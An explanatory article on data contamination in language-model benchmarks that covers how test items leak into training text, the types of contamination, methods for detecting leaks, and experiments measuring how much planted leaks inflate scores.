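# Data contamination in language-model benchmarks and the use of constructed languages to avoid it

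## What contamination is and what an invented language is meant to prevent

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers and outside researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Data contamination occurs when a model gets information about the test items or their answers that lets it answer without using the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. This usually happens because the training text contains the questions. A contaminated score overstates what the model can do, just as an exam mark overstates the ability of a student who saw the questions beforehand.

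One proposed way to avoid contamination is to write the test in a language that the model cannot have learned. In the strictest version, someone invents the language for the test. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how test items leak into training data and on what a high score reflects once they have.

### Benchmarks and the text that models learn from

*Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a set of inputs, a set of expected outputs and a scoring function that compares the model's outputs with the expected ones. In MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which developers have run on nearly every new model for years, the inputs are around 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects, and the score is the percentage the model gets right. Anyone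 can download the questions and answers, which lets laboratories check one another's figures but also puts the answers on the web.

Models get most of their training data from the web. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the training program feeds the model a huge collection of text, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns whatever improves its predictions, including grammar and facts, and it can learn the exact wording of a passage that recurs often enough.

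Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched 46 terabytes of training corpora and recent crawls for benchmark questions. They found 27.7% of a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions in DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte filtered training corpus, counting a question as present when at least 80% of its 50-character stretches occurred somewhere in the corpus. Across all the benchmarks they checked, 82.6% of the questions found in DCLM-baseline appeared next to the correct answer, in the same format as in the benchmark. DCLM-baseline is public, but many developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to infer leaks from the behaviour of those developers' models.

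### How test items get into the corpus

Sometimes a web crawler copies the benchmark's own files. Xu and colleagues also traced less obvious paths. Some benchmarks, such as one built on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, take their questions from the web. Online quizzes and newer benchmarks reuse questions from older benchmarks, and blog posts and research papers print test items as examples. One MMLU question on business finance appeared on an ordinary web page with its four options and a note that the answer was A.

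Programming benchmarks face a particular contamination problem because the solutions are usually public before the benchmark exists. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects, and the programmers' repair for each one is in the project's public history. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company examined could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. In one case, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description never mentioned, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 worked out its name while recalling which version of the software had introduced it.

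Test items can also leak in after pretraining, when developers fine-tune a model on smaller collections of questions and example answers, many of them written by other models. The test items in these collections are often altered. Nvidia's engineers warn in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) that such data can contain paraphrases and translations of benchmark questions, which a search for identical strings misses. They checked their own data against 30 benchmarks and removed the samples related to benchmark questions. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers concentrated their cleaning on a late phase of training because earlier experiments suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end. Developers may also add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard, a route that Reddy M and Karmakar list in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026).

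A leaked copy of a test can contaminate a model even if it is in a different language from the test. In an early experiment, *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), researchers translated the test sets of three benchmarks into other languages and continued the pretraining of two multilingual models on the translations. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small open models on Arabic translations of MMLU test items, and accuracy on the English originals rose in all four. They describe this as a stand-in for real leakage, since they deliberately planted many test items. Still, the models evidently learned something about the content of the questions as well as the Arabic wording, which matters for any plan to translate an old benchmark into a new language.

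### Five types of contamination

Contamination is usually defined as overlap between two collections of text. Chen and colleagues define it as a data point that belongs to both the training set and the test set, and they include items that differ only by a superficial rewrite, such as swapped synonyms. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines it by how information reaches the system. Under this definition, contamination inflates a score when information correlated with the answer arrives in some way other than through the claimed capability. Earlier contact with the material is not contamination in itself. A French test is still valid for a model that learned French verbs from the web, but the score cannot be interpreted if the model learned the answer key.

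They then sort the cases by the remedy that would have prevented each one.

Direct contamination means that the test item itself was in the training text, like the business-finance question above. Angulo and colleagues count a case as direct contamination if keeping the test items private would have prevented it. By that rule, a paraphrased or translated test item also counts, even if a text search would miss it.

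Keeping a test secret does not prevent derivative contamination, in which a model learns from the public documents that the questions are based on. If doctors write a confidential test of genetic diagnosis from published case reports, a model can learn from the reports on the web which symptoms go with which gene, even if the test never leaks. Test writers can guard against this by recording where each item came from and by asking questions whose answer no single document contains.

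A test question can also be contaminated even if it is newly written and draws on no leaked source. If a test supplies the opinion polls from before an election and asks for a forecast, a model whose training text runs past election day can report the winner. To avoid this temporal contamination, the test has to ask about matters still unsettled when the training text ends. Outsiders usually have to take that date on trust.

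Distributional contamination is the hardest type to define. It occurs when test items are new but follow a familiar template, as with school word problems about trains and apples. In 2024 experiments that Angulo and colleagues cite, models that did well on newly written word problems often failed once the testers renamed the characters, changed the numbers or added an irrelevant clause. The remedy is to choose such alterations in advance, score the model on both versions and publish the difference, or to generate new items by a published procedure. Angulo and colleagues set no threshold at which familiarity with a kind of question becomes contamination, and they concede that this type overlaps with the older concern about whether a test measures what its makers claim.

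Finally, a model that can use tools may find the answers during the test, for instance by searching the web. Evaluators guard against this acquired contamination by isolating the model and checking the record of each run.

A private test set, the standard remedy, addresses direct contamination but leaves the other four types open. This claim rests on a good argument and on cases from earlier research. Two outside coders applied the five-type scheme to system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, recording what each disclosed about the five types and three related points. Their median agreement on the 29 documents of the main round was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The figure is low partly because so few documents mention the rarer types, which pushes this kind of statistic towards zero. No document in the final count covered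 all five types.

### What an English score mixes together

The business-finance question shows why a correct answer is hard to interpret. The question is what will probably happen when a firm gives its customers 60 days to pay instead of 30, after all its competitors have done the same. The correct option is a longer average wait for payment, and the other options include higher sales and higher profits.

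A model can choose the correct answer, A, by recall if its training data included the question and answer. It can also rely partly on prior knowledge of English and of what credit periods and collection periods are. Or it can work out during the test that a concession every competitor also offers wins no customers, so the main effect is slower payment. Most right answers presumably draw on a mix of these, and all count equally toward the score.

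Recalling a test item is contamination in any test of ability, but whether prior knowledge is a problem depends on what the evaluator claims the test shows. MMLU is largely a test of knowledge, so a model's prior knowledge of accounting is what its accounting questions are meant to measure. The same knowledge is a problem when the claim is about reasoning, because the model can use it to skip the steps the test was meant to elicit. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a model that has seen three school mathematics questions and may have to reason through the fourth. After ten thousand, it can complete the next one as a familiar pattern, even though that exact question is new to it. Distributional contamination is therefore hard to define cleanly, since people also get good at mathematics through this kind of practice.

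For recall alone the arithmetic is simple. Take an imaginary benchmark of 1,000 questions and a model whose true ability is 60%, meaning that it would get 60% right if none had leaked. Suppose that 200 of the questions were in its training text and that it answers those at 95%. It gets 190 of the 200 leaked questions and 480 of the other 800, which makes 670, or

0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67%.

Suppose a model's true ability on a benchmark is 60%, but 20% of the questions leaked into its training data and it answers 95% of those correctly. Its score is then 67%, which is inflated by 7 points. The inflation equals the leaked share multiplied by the gap between accuracy on leaked questions and true ability, here 0.2 × 35. The same leak would therefore raise the score of a model with a true ability of 90% by only 1 point. A model with a true ability of 65% and no leaked questions would rank below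 the contaminated model despite being better.

To work back from the reported 67% to a true score of 60%, the evaluator needs to know which questions leaked and how the model would have done on them otherwise. Leaked questions may well be easier than the rest, for example because they are textbook standards. If the model would have got 80% of the 200 leaked questions right anyway, its true score is 64% and the leak added only 3 points. This calculation does not work for distributional contamination, because no particular set of questions has leaked.

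### Languages that a model may not know

Rewording a question can weaken a model's recall of it, but the new wording is still English, so the model still benefits from the enormous amount of English text it was trained on. Changing the language also removes some of that advantage, and how much depends on the language.

A low-resource language is a natural language with little digital text available for training. Such languages also have few tests. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) describes an audit in which 36% of languages appeared in only one dataset. Models may still have been trained on some text in a low-resource language. In *LingGym* (2025), researchers gave models sentences in little-documented languages with no grammar notes or other help, and all the models beat the 25% expected from guessing on the four-way questions. The researchers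 took this as a sign that the pretraining data had included some of the material. A language is unseen, in the strict sense, only if the training data contain no text in it and no description of it.

A constructed language, or conlang, is one that people or, more recently, programs have deliberately designed. Esperanto was created in the hope of international peace, and Klingon was created for *Star Trek*. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divides conlangs into a posteriori languages, which take or adapt their words from natural languages, and a priori languages, whose words are made from scratch. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights opens by stating that all human beings are born free and equal. In Interlingua, an a posteriori language, this begins "Tote le esseres human nasce libere", and a reader of English or Spanish can guess most of it. In Kotava, an a priori language,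 it begins "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf", which the same reader could not guess.

The division concerns only vocabulary. An a priori language may have ordinary grammar and be widely available online. Klingon is a priori, yet Jeong and colleagues gathered about 40,000 Klingon sentences with English translations. An invented language is unseen only if nothing in or about it had reached the web when the model's developers collected their data.

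*The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces an invented language called Camlang, with a grammar book and a bilingual dictionary. The paper translates questions from an English benchmark of everyday knowledge into Camlang, and a model must use the two books to understand and answer them. This is a form of in-context language learning, which means using a language only from the grammar, dictionary or examples in the prompt. The idea is that a model with no Camlang in its training text cannot recall the language or the wording of a question, so it must apply the rules it is given.

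## How to test whether a benchmark has leaked

Developers are best placed to check for leaks because they hold the training text, but few report doing so. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found contamination tests in only three. Outsiders can use only what a developer makes available, which is sometimes the training text, sometimes the probabilities the model assigns to each token, and often just the model's answers.

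### Searching the training text

If the training corpus is public, an evaluator can search it for the test items. Evaluators usually search for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Suppose an evaluator searches for 8-grams and flags an item when the matching runs cover more than 70% of its tokens. A 40-token question contains 33 overlapping 8-grams. If a web page in the corpus repeats the question's first 30 tokens, 23 of the 8-grams match and cover 75% of the question, so the evaluator flags it.

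The percentage depends on what the evaluator counts, and *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) describes three ways of counting. If two non-overlapping 8-grams from a 40-token question match and nothing else does, the score is 6% as a share of the n-grams (2 of 33), 40% as a share of the tokens covered (16 of 40), and 20% if only the longest match counts (8 of 40). Contamination rates from different audits are therefore hard to compare. Items of fewer than eight words contain no 8-grams, as *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) points out. *Latxa* (2024), which presents a language model for Basque, sets no threshold and reports matches at a range of lengths instead.

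A match may also be harmless. One of the Basque test sets overlapped heavily with the training data, even at long n-gram lengths, because its passages came from Wikipedia. The developers did not count this as contamination, since the questions and answers did not appear alongside the passages. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a search for shared 13-word runs matched under 0.3% of items in nine of twelve benchmarks. The other three, including MMLU, shared encyclopedic passages with the corpus but not answers. But most of the questions that Xu and colleagues found in the corpus they searched were next to the correct answer, so someone has to look at the matches to tell the two cases apart. *WinoWhat* (2025) automated this step by taking the longest run of each test sentence that occurred in the corpus, extracting the 100 words around it, and having OpenAI's o1 model judge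 whether the whole sentence was there. This also catches copies broken up by stray formatting.

A search for exact runs of tokens is easy to defeat. Replacing every eighth word of a 40-token question leaves 35 tokens intact but no matching 8-gram, so the score drops to zero. A translation usually leaves nothing to match. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) introduces a search tool that finds near matches as well as exact ones. Its developers ran it on benchmark questions against a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. They checked by hand the items that only the looser search had flagged and confirmed 36 as contaminated, or 1.4% of the sample. This count includes only rewordings close enough for the tool to catch.

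### Membership inference from token probabilities

Most developers keep their training corpus secret, but anyone can compute token probabilities for a model with public weights, and some commercial providers reveal them. Membership inference uses these probabilities to try to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. Training on a text makes it more probable to the model, so the simplest method flags any text that the model predicts well. However, some text is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it.

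Later methods try to correct for this, and *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reviews several of them. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable k% of tokens in a text. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model did not expect, while a memorized one contains fewer. Its successor, Min-K%++, rescales the score on the theory that a training text looks more probable than its near neighbours. Other methods compare the model with a reference model that has not seen the text.

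Researchers usually grade these methods by AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. Some early methods scored well because researchers took the training texts from before the model's cutoff date and the unseen texts from after it, so the two groups differed in topic and style. Braun cites work in which a classifier that never queried the model could tell the groups apart. When researchers drew both groups from the same source, the methods did barely better than chance.

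That left it unclear whether training on a text leaves no trace or the methods miss it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, settled much of this with a controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and their order. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. Then they repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training with the chosen documents in place of some of the original text. They used the institute's own run as the comparison because its data were otherwise identical.

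For documents new to the model, a single exposure made each token about 2% more probable on average, but the effect varied so much between documents that it seldom identified individual ones. Methods without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. Even with a perfect reference model, which no outsider would have, the AUC was 0.767. When Banaei and colleagues set the threshold to wrongly flag only 1% of unseen documents, the main method detected 3.8% of the inserted documents.

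A test that catches about 4% of leaked questions and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones is of little use for judging single questions. If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions had leaked, an evaluator using it would flag about 4 of them, along with 9 of the 900 clean ones.

Testing a whole collection works much better, because the small effects add up. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting the leak at the 5% significance level, and most benchmarks have far more items. But that result depends on having unseen texts of the same kind and a nearly identical reference model. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference was a separate run of the same recipe, and 87 when it was the published checkpoint from which the training stage had started. Neither reference is available for a model with a secret recipe.

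The matched texts matter because a model also improves on text that resembles its training data. Papers from arXiv, a public archive of research papers, that Banaei and colleagues never inserted became about 4% more probable per token, which is more than a paper gained from its own insertion. Similarly, a model trained on many school mathematics problems will find an unseen problem more probable, and an evaluator without a matched control could mistake this for a leak. Repetition makes a leak easier to detect, since the effect of insertion grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and most inserted papers became detectable between four and eight exposures.

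### The order test

Unlike in most documents, the order of the questions in a benchmark usually carries no meaning. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) bases a test on this. A model should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders unless it was trained on the benchmark's file. Repeated training on the file may have taught it which question follows which.

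The evaluator joins the questions into one long text in the published order and computes the probability that the model assigns to it. The next step is to shuffle the questions at random m times and compute the probability of each shuffled text. The p-value is

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1).

Suppose the evaluator makes 999 shuffles and none of them scores as high as the published order. Then p = (0 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 1/1,000, where the 1 added to each count is the published order itself. If the model had no information about the file, each of the 1,000 orders would be equally likely to score highest, so a clean model would produce this result once in a thousand tests on average. The probability that the model is clean also depends on how likely a leak was in the first place, so it is not the same as p.

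With 999 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/1,000, and smaller values need more computing. Oren and colleagues avoid this limit by cutting the file into about 50 pieces. Within each piece, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

They tried the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. It detected all seven sets that appeared in the training text ten or more times but missed the three that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In a further experiment, reliable detection required around four copies. They also tested five public models on eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. Since they had run nearly 40 tests, they treated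 this result as borderline.

The test gives false alarms if the published order is not arbitrary, for example because the items carry running numbers or similar questions sit together. Oren and colleagues suspected this in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files. A benchmark's makers can easily prevent the problem by shuffling the items before publication and announcing that they did so. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged several. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one because the test misses items that leaked one at a time, in a different order, or in paraphrase.

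### Watermarked rewordings

An evaluator can also compare the published wording of an item with other wordings of the same content. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) presents a method based on this comparison, which benchmark makers apply before release. A language model rewrites each item several times. During each rewrite, a program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and nudges the model towards words on one of them, leaving a statistical watermark that readers do not notice. The makers publish one version of each item and keep the others private.

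To test a suspect model, the benchmark's creators compute how well it predicts each version, then use a paired t-test to see whether it predicts the public versions consistently better than the private ones. The versions differ only in their random keys, so consistently better predictions of the public versions suggest that the model was trained on them. Rastogi and colleagues tested this method, STAMP, by continuing the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model on text that included four watermarked benchmarks, each appearing once and making up less than 0.001% of the data. STAMP detected all four, with p-values between about 0.000007 and 0.0007. Standard membership inference did no better than guessing on the same model.

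The method cannot be used in this form on benchmarks that are already public. *State and Fate* adapted it by having a model write nine paraphrases of each published item and measuring the gap between the original and the paraphrases. Rastogi and colleagues had warned against comparing human-written text with a model's rewording. A simple word-counting classifier could tell the two apart on four of their five datasets, and language models tend to favour model-written text. That preference could hide a leak in the adapted version. The paraphrases are also likely to be worse in languages that the rewriting model knows poorly, which complicates comparisons between languages.

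### Tests that need only the model's answers

Many commercial providers reveal no probabilities, so an evaluator can only send text and read the reply. One option is to quiz the model on whether it recognises a test item. In the version of the Data Contamination Quiz (DCQ) used in *State and Fate*, another model writes four near-copies of the item by swapping in synonyms. The evaluator first gives the suspect model only the near-copies, to check whether it picks some answer positions more often than others. They then put the original in a position the model tends not to pick and ask it to choose the exact text. With five options, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

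A rate well above 20% suggests that the model recognizes the wording, but the result depends heavily on how the quiz is built. If the near-copies are too close to the original, even a model that has seen the item cannot pick out the original, which made eight of the 85 quiz sets uninformative. Clumsy near-copies inflate the rate, because a model can reject them for their misspellings even if it has never seen the item. The prompt also names the benchmark, and giving models the same 100 English questions under two different benchmark names changed the recognition rate by between 1 and 23 percentage points, depending on the model.

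Another approach, which Braun also reviews, is to hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. A model can often work out the correct answer, but the wording of a wrong option is harder to derive from the question, so an exact match is a sign that the model memorized it. This evidence is weak if the option is obvious, such as "higher profits" in a business question. A failure may only mean that the model did not follow the unusual instruction.

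*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that compares a model's predictions with and without related text in the prompt. The auditor gives the model the start of a text and checks whether it predicts the next token correctly, then repeats the test with excerpts from three similar texts in the same dataset placed in front. The excerpts tend to correct the model's mistakes if the dataset is new to it, and to spoil correct predictions if it has memorized the text. The contamination score is the number of predictions spoiled as a share of all those corrected or spoiled. In a patent text from one small model's training data, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, a score of 85%. In a newer patent text, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, a score of 9%.

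Only about one position in ten changes, so Lau and colleagues select 16 tokens to query in each of 100 texts, mostly words that the text shares with the excerpts. At two requests per token, an audit takes at most 3,200 requests. Across 11 open models with known training data, the average AUC for telling seen datasets from unseen ones was 0.952. Min-K%, which needs token probabilities, reached 0.599 on the same task. The unseen datasets were newer than the training data, though, so part of the difference may come from the date problem that inflated earlier membership-inference results.

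The audit did not work well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant would instead of continuing the text, which made their scores unreliable. Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models showed no clear difference between widely copied datasets and new ones. On all five models, MMLU scored no higher than the new datasets. Much of MMLU is on the web, so the audit probably missed contamination. A strong model already predicts familiar prose almost perfectly, so the extra context can change few of its predictions. The audit also requires users to be able to write the beginning of the model's reply, a feature some providers have withdrawn.

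### Whether a positive result is proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no form of membership inference on ordinary text can show convincingly that a company used particular data. They focus mainly on copyright disputes, but the argument also applies to benchmarks. A test is convincing only if it rarely flags a model that did not train on the text. Measuring this false positive rate would require many copies of the same model trained on everything except that text. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model would cost too much.

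Researchers have tried substitutes for those missing copies. Texts from after the cutoff date differ in subject and style. Texts from just before and just after it are more alike, but the developer may have last collected that source a year earlier, in which case none of the suspected texts were in the training data. Another option could be to compare a published book with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object to this by imagining that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that had never read the books would still find "Harry Potter" more probable, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages that use the name.

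They accept three kinds of evidence, none of which requires a retrained model. The first is a canary, a random string that the publisher hides in a page before release. If the string was drawn at random from 1,000 candidates and the model assigns it the highest probability, the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The second is a watermark with a random key, and the third is the extraction of a long passage word for word from the model. The order test can meet the same standard if the makers shuffled their benchmark at random, because the published order then acts as a canary. Its p-value of 1/1,000 is calculated the same way.

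*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the objection by treating inclusion in the training data like a treatment in a medical study. It adjusts for known differences between seen and unseen texts, as statisticians do when a treatment was not assigned at random. This gives a fairer estimate of how well a detection method works on average, without retraining the model, but it does not show that a model used one particular text. The adjustment also requires that every text could have been either included or excluded, which is hard to claim of an article about events after the training cutoff.

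Zhang and colleagues' objection is strongest in court, where someone wants to prove that a company copied a specific work. An evaluator wants to know whether to trust a score. If a model learned the answers from web pages discussing a benchmark and not from the benchmark's own file, an accusation of copying would be false, but the score may still be inflated. The Harry Potter case is therefore a weaker objection for an evaluator. Mismatched comparison texts are still a problem, because a difference in style could lead an evaluator to reject a valid score.

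### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Most of these methods were developed for models that had only been pretrained. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers, and this can hide an earlier leak. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on data that included half the questions from six benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model, and then tried ten detection methods. Several worked at first, and one that uses a reference model reached an average AUC of 0.89 on one of the two models. After a short period of reinforcement learning on other problems, detection became much worse, while the models' benchmark scores stayed inflated.

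Reinforcement learning had made the models more confident in general, so the gap between the probabilities they assigned to leaked and clean questions shrank. Wang and colleagues traced much of this to a term in common algorithms for it that limits how far one update can move the model. A simpler procedure, which trains the model on its own correct answers, did not shrink the gap until they added that term.

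In another experiment they fine-tuned a capable reasoning model on benchmark questions with worked reasoning as the last step of training. Scores rose sharply, yet almost every detection method did about as well as guessing, because the model had become more confident on similar unseen questions as well as on the leaked ones. A developer who wanted to cheat could do this with little risk of being caught.

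Leaks during reinforcement learning are also hard to find. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that detection methods based on probabilities are unreliable there. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports that training Qwen2-7B on mathematics questions left a far stronger trace with ordinary fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of a given answer text, while reinforcement learning rewards any route to the right result. This kind of leak may also do less harm, since adding the test questions to the reinforcement-learning data did not significantly raise scores in Wang and colleagues' short runs.

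Traces from pretraining seem to last longer. Banaei and colleagues put their models through the full official post-training, including two stages of reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average effect remained. Lau and colleagues also found that later training left their signal mostly intact, although the models they tested had mainly gone through ordinary fine-tuning. The type of text may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning on mathematics changes how a model writes solutions, which is what Wang and colleagues measured, but it may have less effect on how the model predicts an encyclopedia article.

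Researchers with access to a model's weights have begun to look for traces of leaked benchmarks in its internal activations. *LaRA* (2026) describes one such method for detecting leaks during reinforcement learning. Braun tried a similar approach on models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated and found no reliable signal. The one nominally significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for the uncertainty in a correction that the method relies on.

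### The methods side by side

| Method | Access needed | What a positive shows | What a negative leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram search | Training corpus | The item's wording is in the corpus; the answer may not be | Paraphrases, translations, and data outside the searched corpus |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities and, in practice, a close reference model | A set of texts is more probable than matched unseen texts | Leaks of single items, and leaks hidden by reinforcement learning |
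| Order test | Token probabilities and an arbitrary item order | The model has learned the published order | Files seen only a few times; items leaked singly, reordered or reworded |
| STAMP | Token probabilities and watermarking before release | The model trained on the published version | Leaks of the content in other wording |
| Recognition quiz (DCQ) | Answers | The model picks out the original wording | Recognition hidden by near-copies that are too similar |
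| Hidden wrong option | Answers | The model reproduces wording that is hard to guess | Leaks that raise the score but that the model cannot recite |
| Next-token audit | Answers that continue a supplied text | The dataset behaves like known training data | Leaks in strong models, whose predictions rarely change |

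## How much leaked test items raise a score

An evaluator who detects a leak still has to measure how many points it added. Leaked questions may be easier than clean ones, so a higher score on them may not come from the leak. Researchers therefore plant test items in a model's training data and compare its score with that of a model trained on the same data without them.

### A planted leak in machine translation

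The fullest multilingual experiment of this kind is in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025), which leaked translation tests into the pretraining data of two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on 325 billion tokens, of which 60% were English, 35% were in other languages and 5% were parallel text (sentences paired with their translations). The main test came from WMT'23, the 2023 round of an annual translation competition, and covered ten pairings of English, German, Russian, Czech, Ukrainian and Hebrew.

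The researchers first searched the corpus for the test items and found that about 10% were already there. They dropped these from the tests and trained a clean model of each size. To create a leak, they took a copy of the clean model saved partway through training, replaced less than 5% of the examples in each later batch with test items, and finished training with everything else unchanged. This reduced the computation by more than half. It also gave the clean and contaminated models the same starting point and the same order of data, so few other differences could explain a gap between their scores.

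The experiment covered 42 leak conditions at each model size. The leaked text was the sentence to be translated, its reference translation, or both in the format of the test. It appeared 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or was spread between the 30% and 90% marks. Each item appeared 1, 10 or 100 times.

The score was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a human reference. Leaking the sentence and its translation together consistently raised the score. The largest gains were about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one, and on average the larger model gained 2.5 times as much.

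Translated sentence pairs are also good training material, so the models might have become better translators in general. Kocyigit and colleagues checked this with the WMT'24 test, which they had not leaked and which has new sentences for five of the same language pairs. The contaminated models gained up to 26 points more on the leaked test than on the clean one, so most of the improvement was specific to the sentences in their training data.

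Leaking only one side of each pair made little difference. Leaking both sides as separate, unlabelled texts raised scores more than leaking one side but less than leaking matched pairs, and the larger model's score rose more than the smaller model's. This matters in practice because websites often store a test's sentences and its reference translations in different files.

The timing of the leak also affected the score. When 100 copies of the German-to-English test appeared early in the larger model's training, they caused a spike of about 70 BLEU points, which shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. A later leak caused a smaller spike but left more inflation at the end. Copies spread through training caused no spike but the most final inflation. This is the most realistic case, since developers usually shuffle their training data.

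Kocyigit and colleagues also leaked translations into English from Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba, which they had deliberately left out of the corpus. The clean 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.1, 1.5 and 1.4 on them. After 100 copies of the test were leaked, the scores were 0.7, 1.8 and 1.3. Scores this low mean the model cannot translate these languages at all, even after seeing the answers 100 times. Even immediately after the leak, scores rose by only 1 to 3 points. The researchers concluded that a model needs some grasp of a language before it can benefit from leaked answers in it.

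Among the languages that the models did know, leaks helped more with translation out of English than into it, although the models were worse at translating out of English before the leak. If both results hold for larger models, leaks raise scores most in languages that a model knows a little. A test in a language absent from the training data might then remain useful for a while after it leaks, but the evidence covers only three languages and two models of at most 8 billion parameters, which is too little to rely on.

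Kocyigit and colleagues used only one random seed and one data ordering, and scores on individual language pairs fluctuated between checkpoints, so they rely on averages. They also caution that a gain of 5 BLEU points does not mean the same thing at different points on the scale, and that the effect of model size may not continue beyond 8 billion parameters.

### English benchmarks in the pretraining data

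Even a few copies of a multiple-choice question in the training data can raise a model's score on it. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, added questions from seven English benchmarks, including MMLU, to the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, and held out 10,000 questions for comparison. Their largest model correctly answered 52% of the held-out questions, 68% of those it had seen four times, 82% of those seen twelve times and 95% of those seen 144 times. From a model about half that size, they estimated that a single copy could add up to 3 percentage points.

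These models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio researchers call Chinchilla after the model that popularised it. Many recent models train on at least ten times as much text per parameter, and the extra text reduces the gain from leaked questions. Bordt and colleagues planted questions early in a small model's training, then continued on fresh text. After five times the Chinchilla amount, even questions the model had seen 144 times gave it no advantage. When they repeated the experiment on OLMo-7B, a larger open model, four copies each of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of its remaining training. New text seems to cause this forgetting, because some of the gain always remained when they trained the small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

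Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found the same dilution at a larger scale. They randomly assigned test items to appear between 0 and 256 times in the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. At the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion. A model trained on the items only in the first quarter of its training had forgotten them by the end. In the smaller corpus, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks. Apart from a few small gains, contamination did not improve accuracy on questions from the same benchmarks that were left out of the corpus. Training on paraphrases of MMLU questions did not improve accuracy on the originals either.

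A test in which the model has to write out a solution takes many more leaked copies to inflate than a multiple-choice test. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, planted between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, in the training data of models with up to 344 million parameters. Up to 10 copies had almost no effect, and at around 100 the scores jumped to the maximum. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to practically zero. Adding randomness to the choice of each token also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models, by a factor of up to 40. A memorised solution is fragile because the model has to reproduce all of it, while on a multiple-choice question it only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. These models were tiny and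 could not do the mathematics without a leak, so a larger model might gain more from fewer copies.

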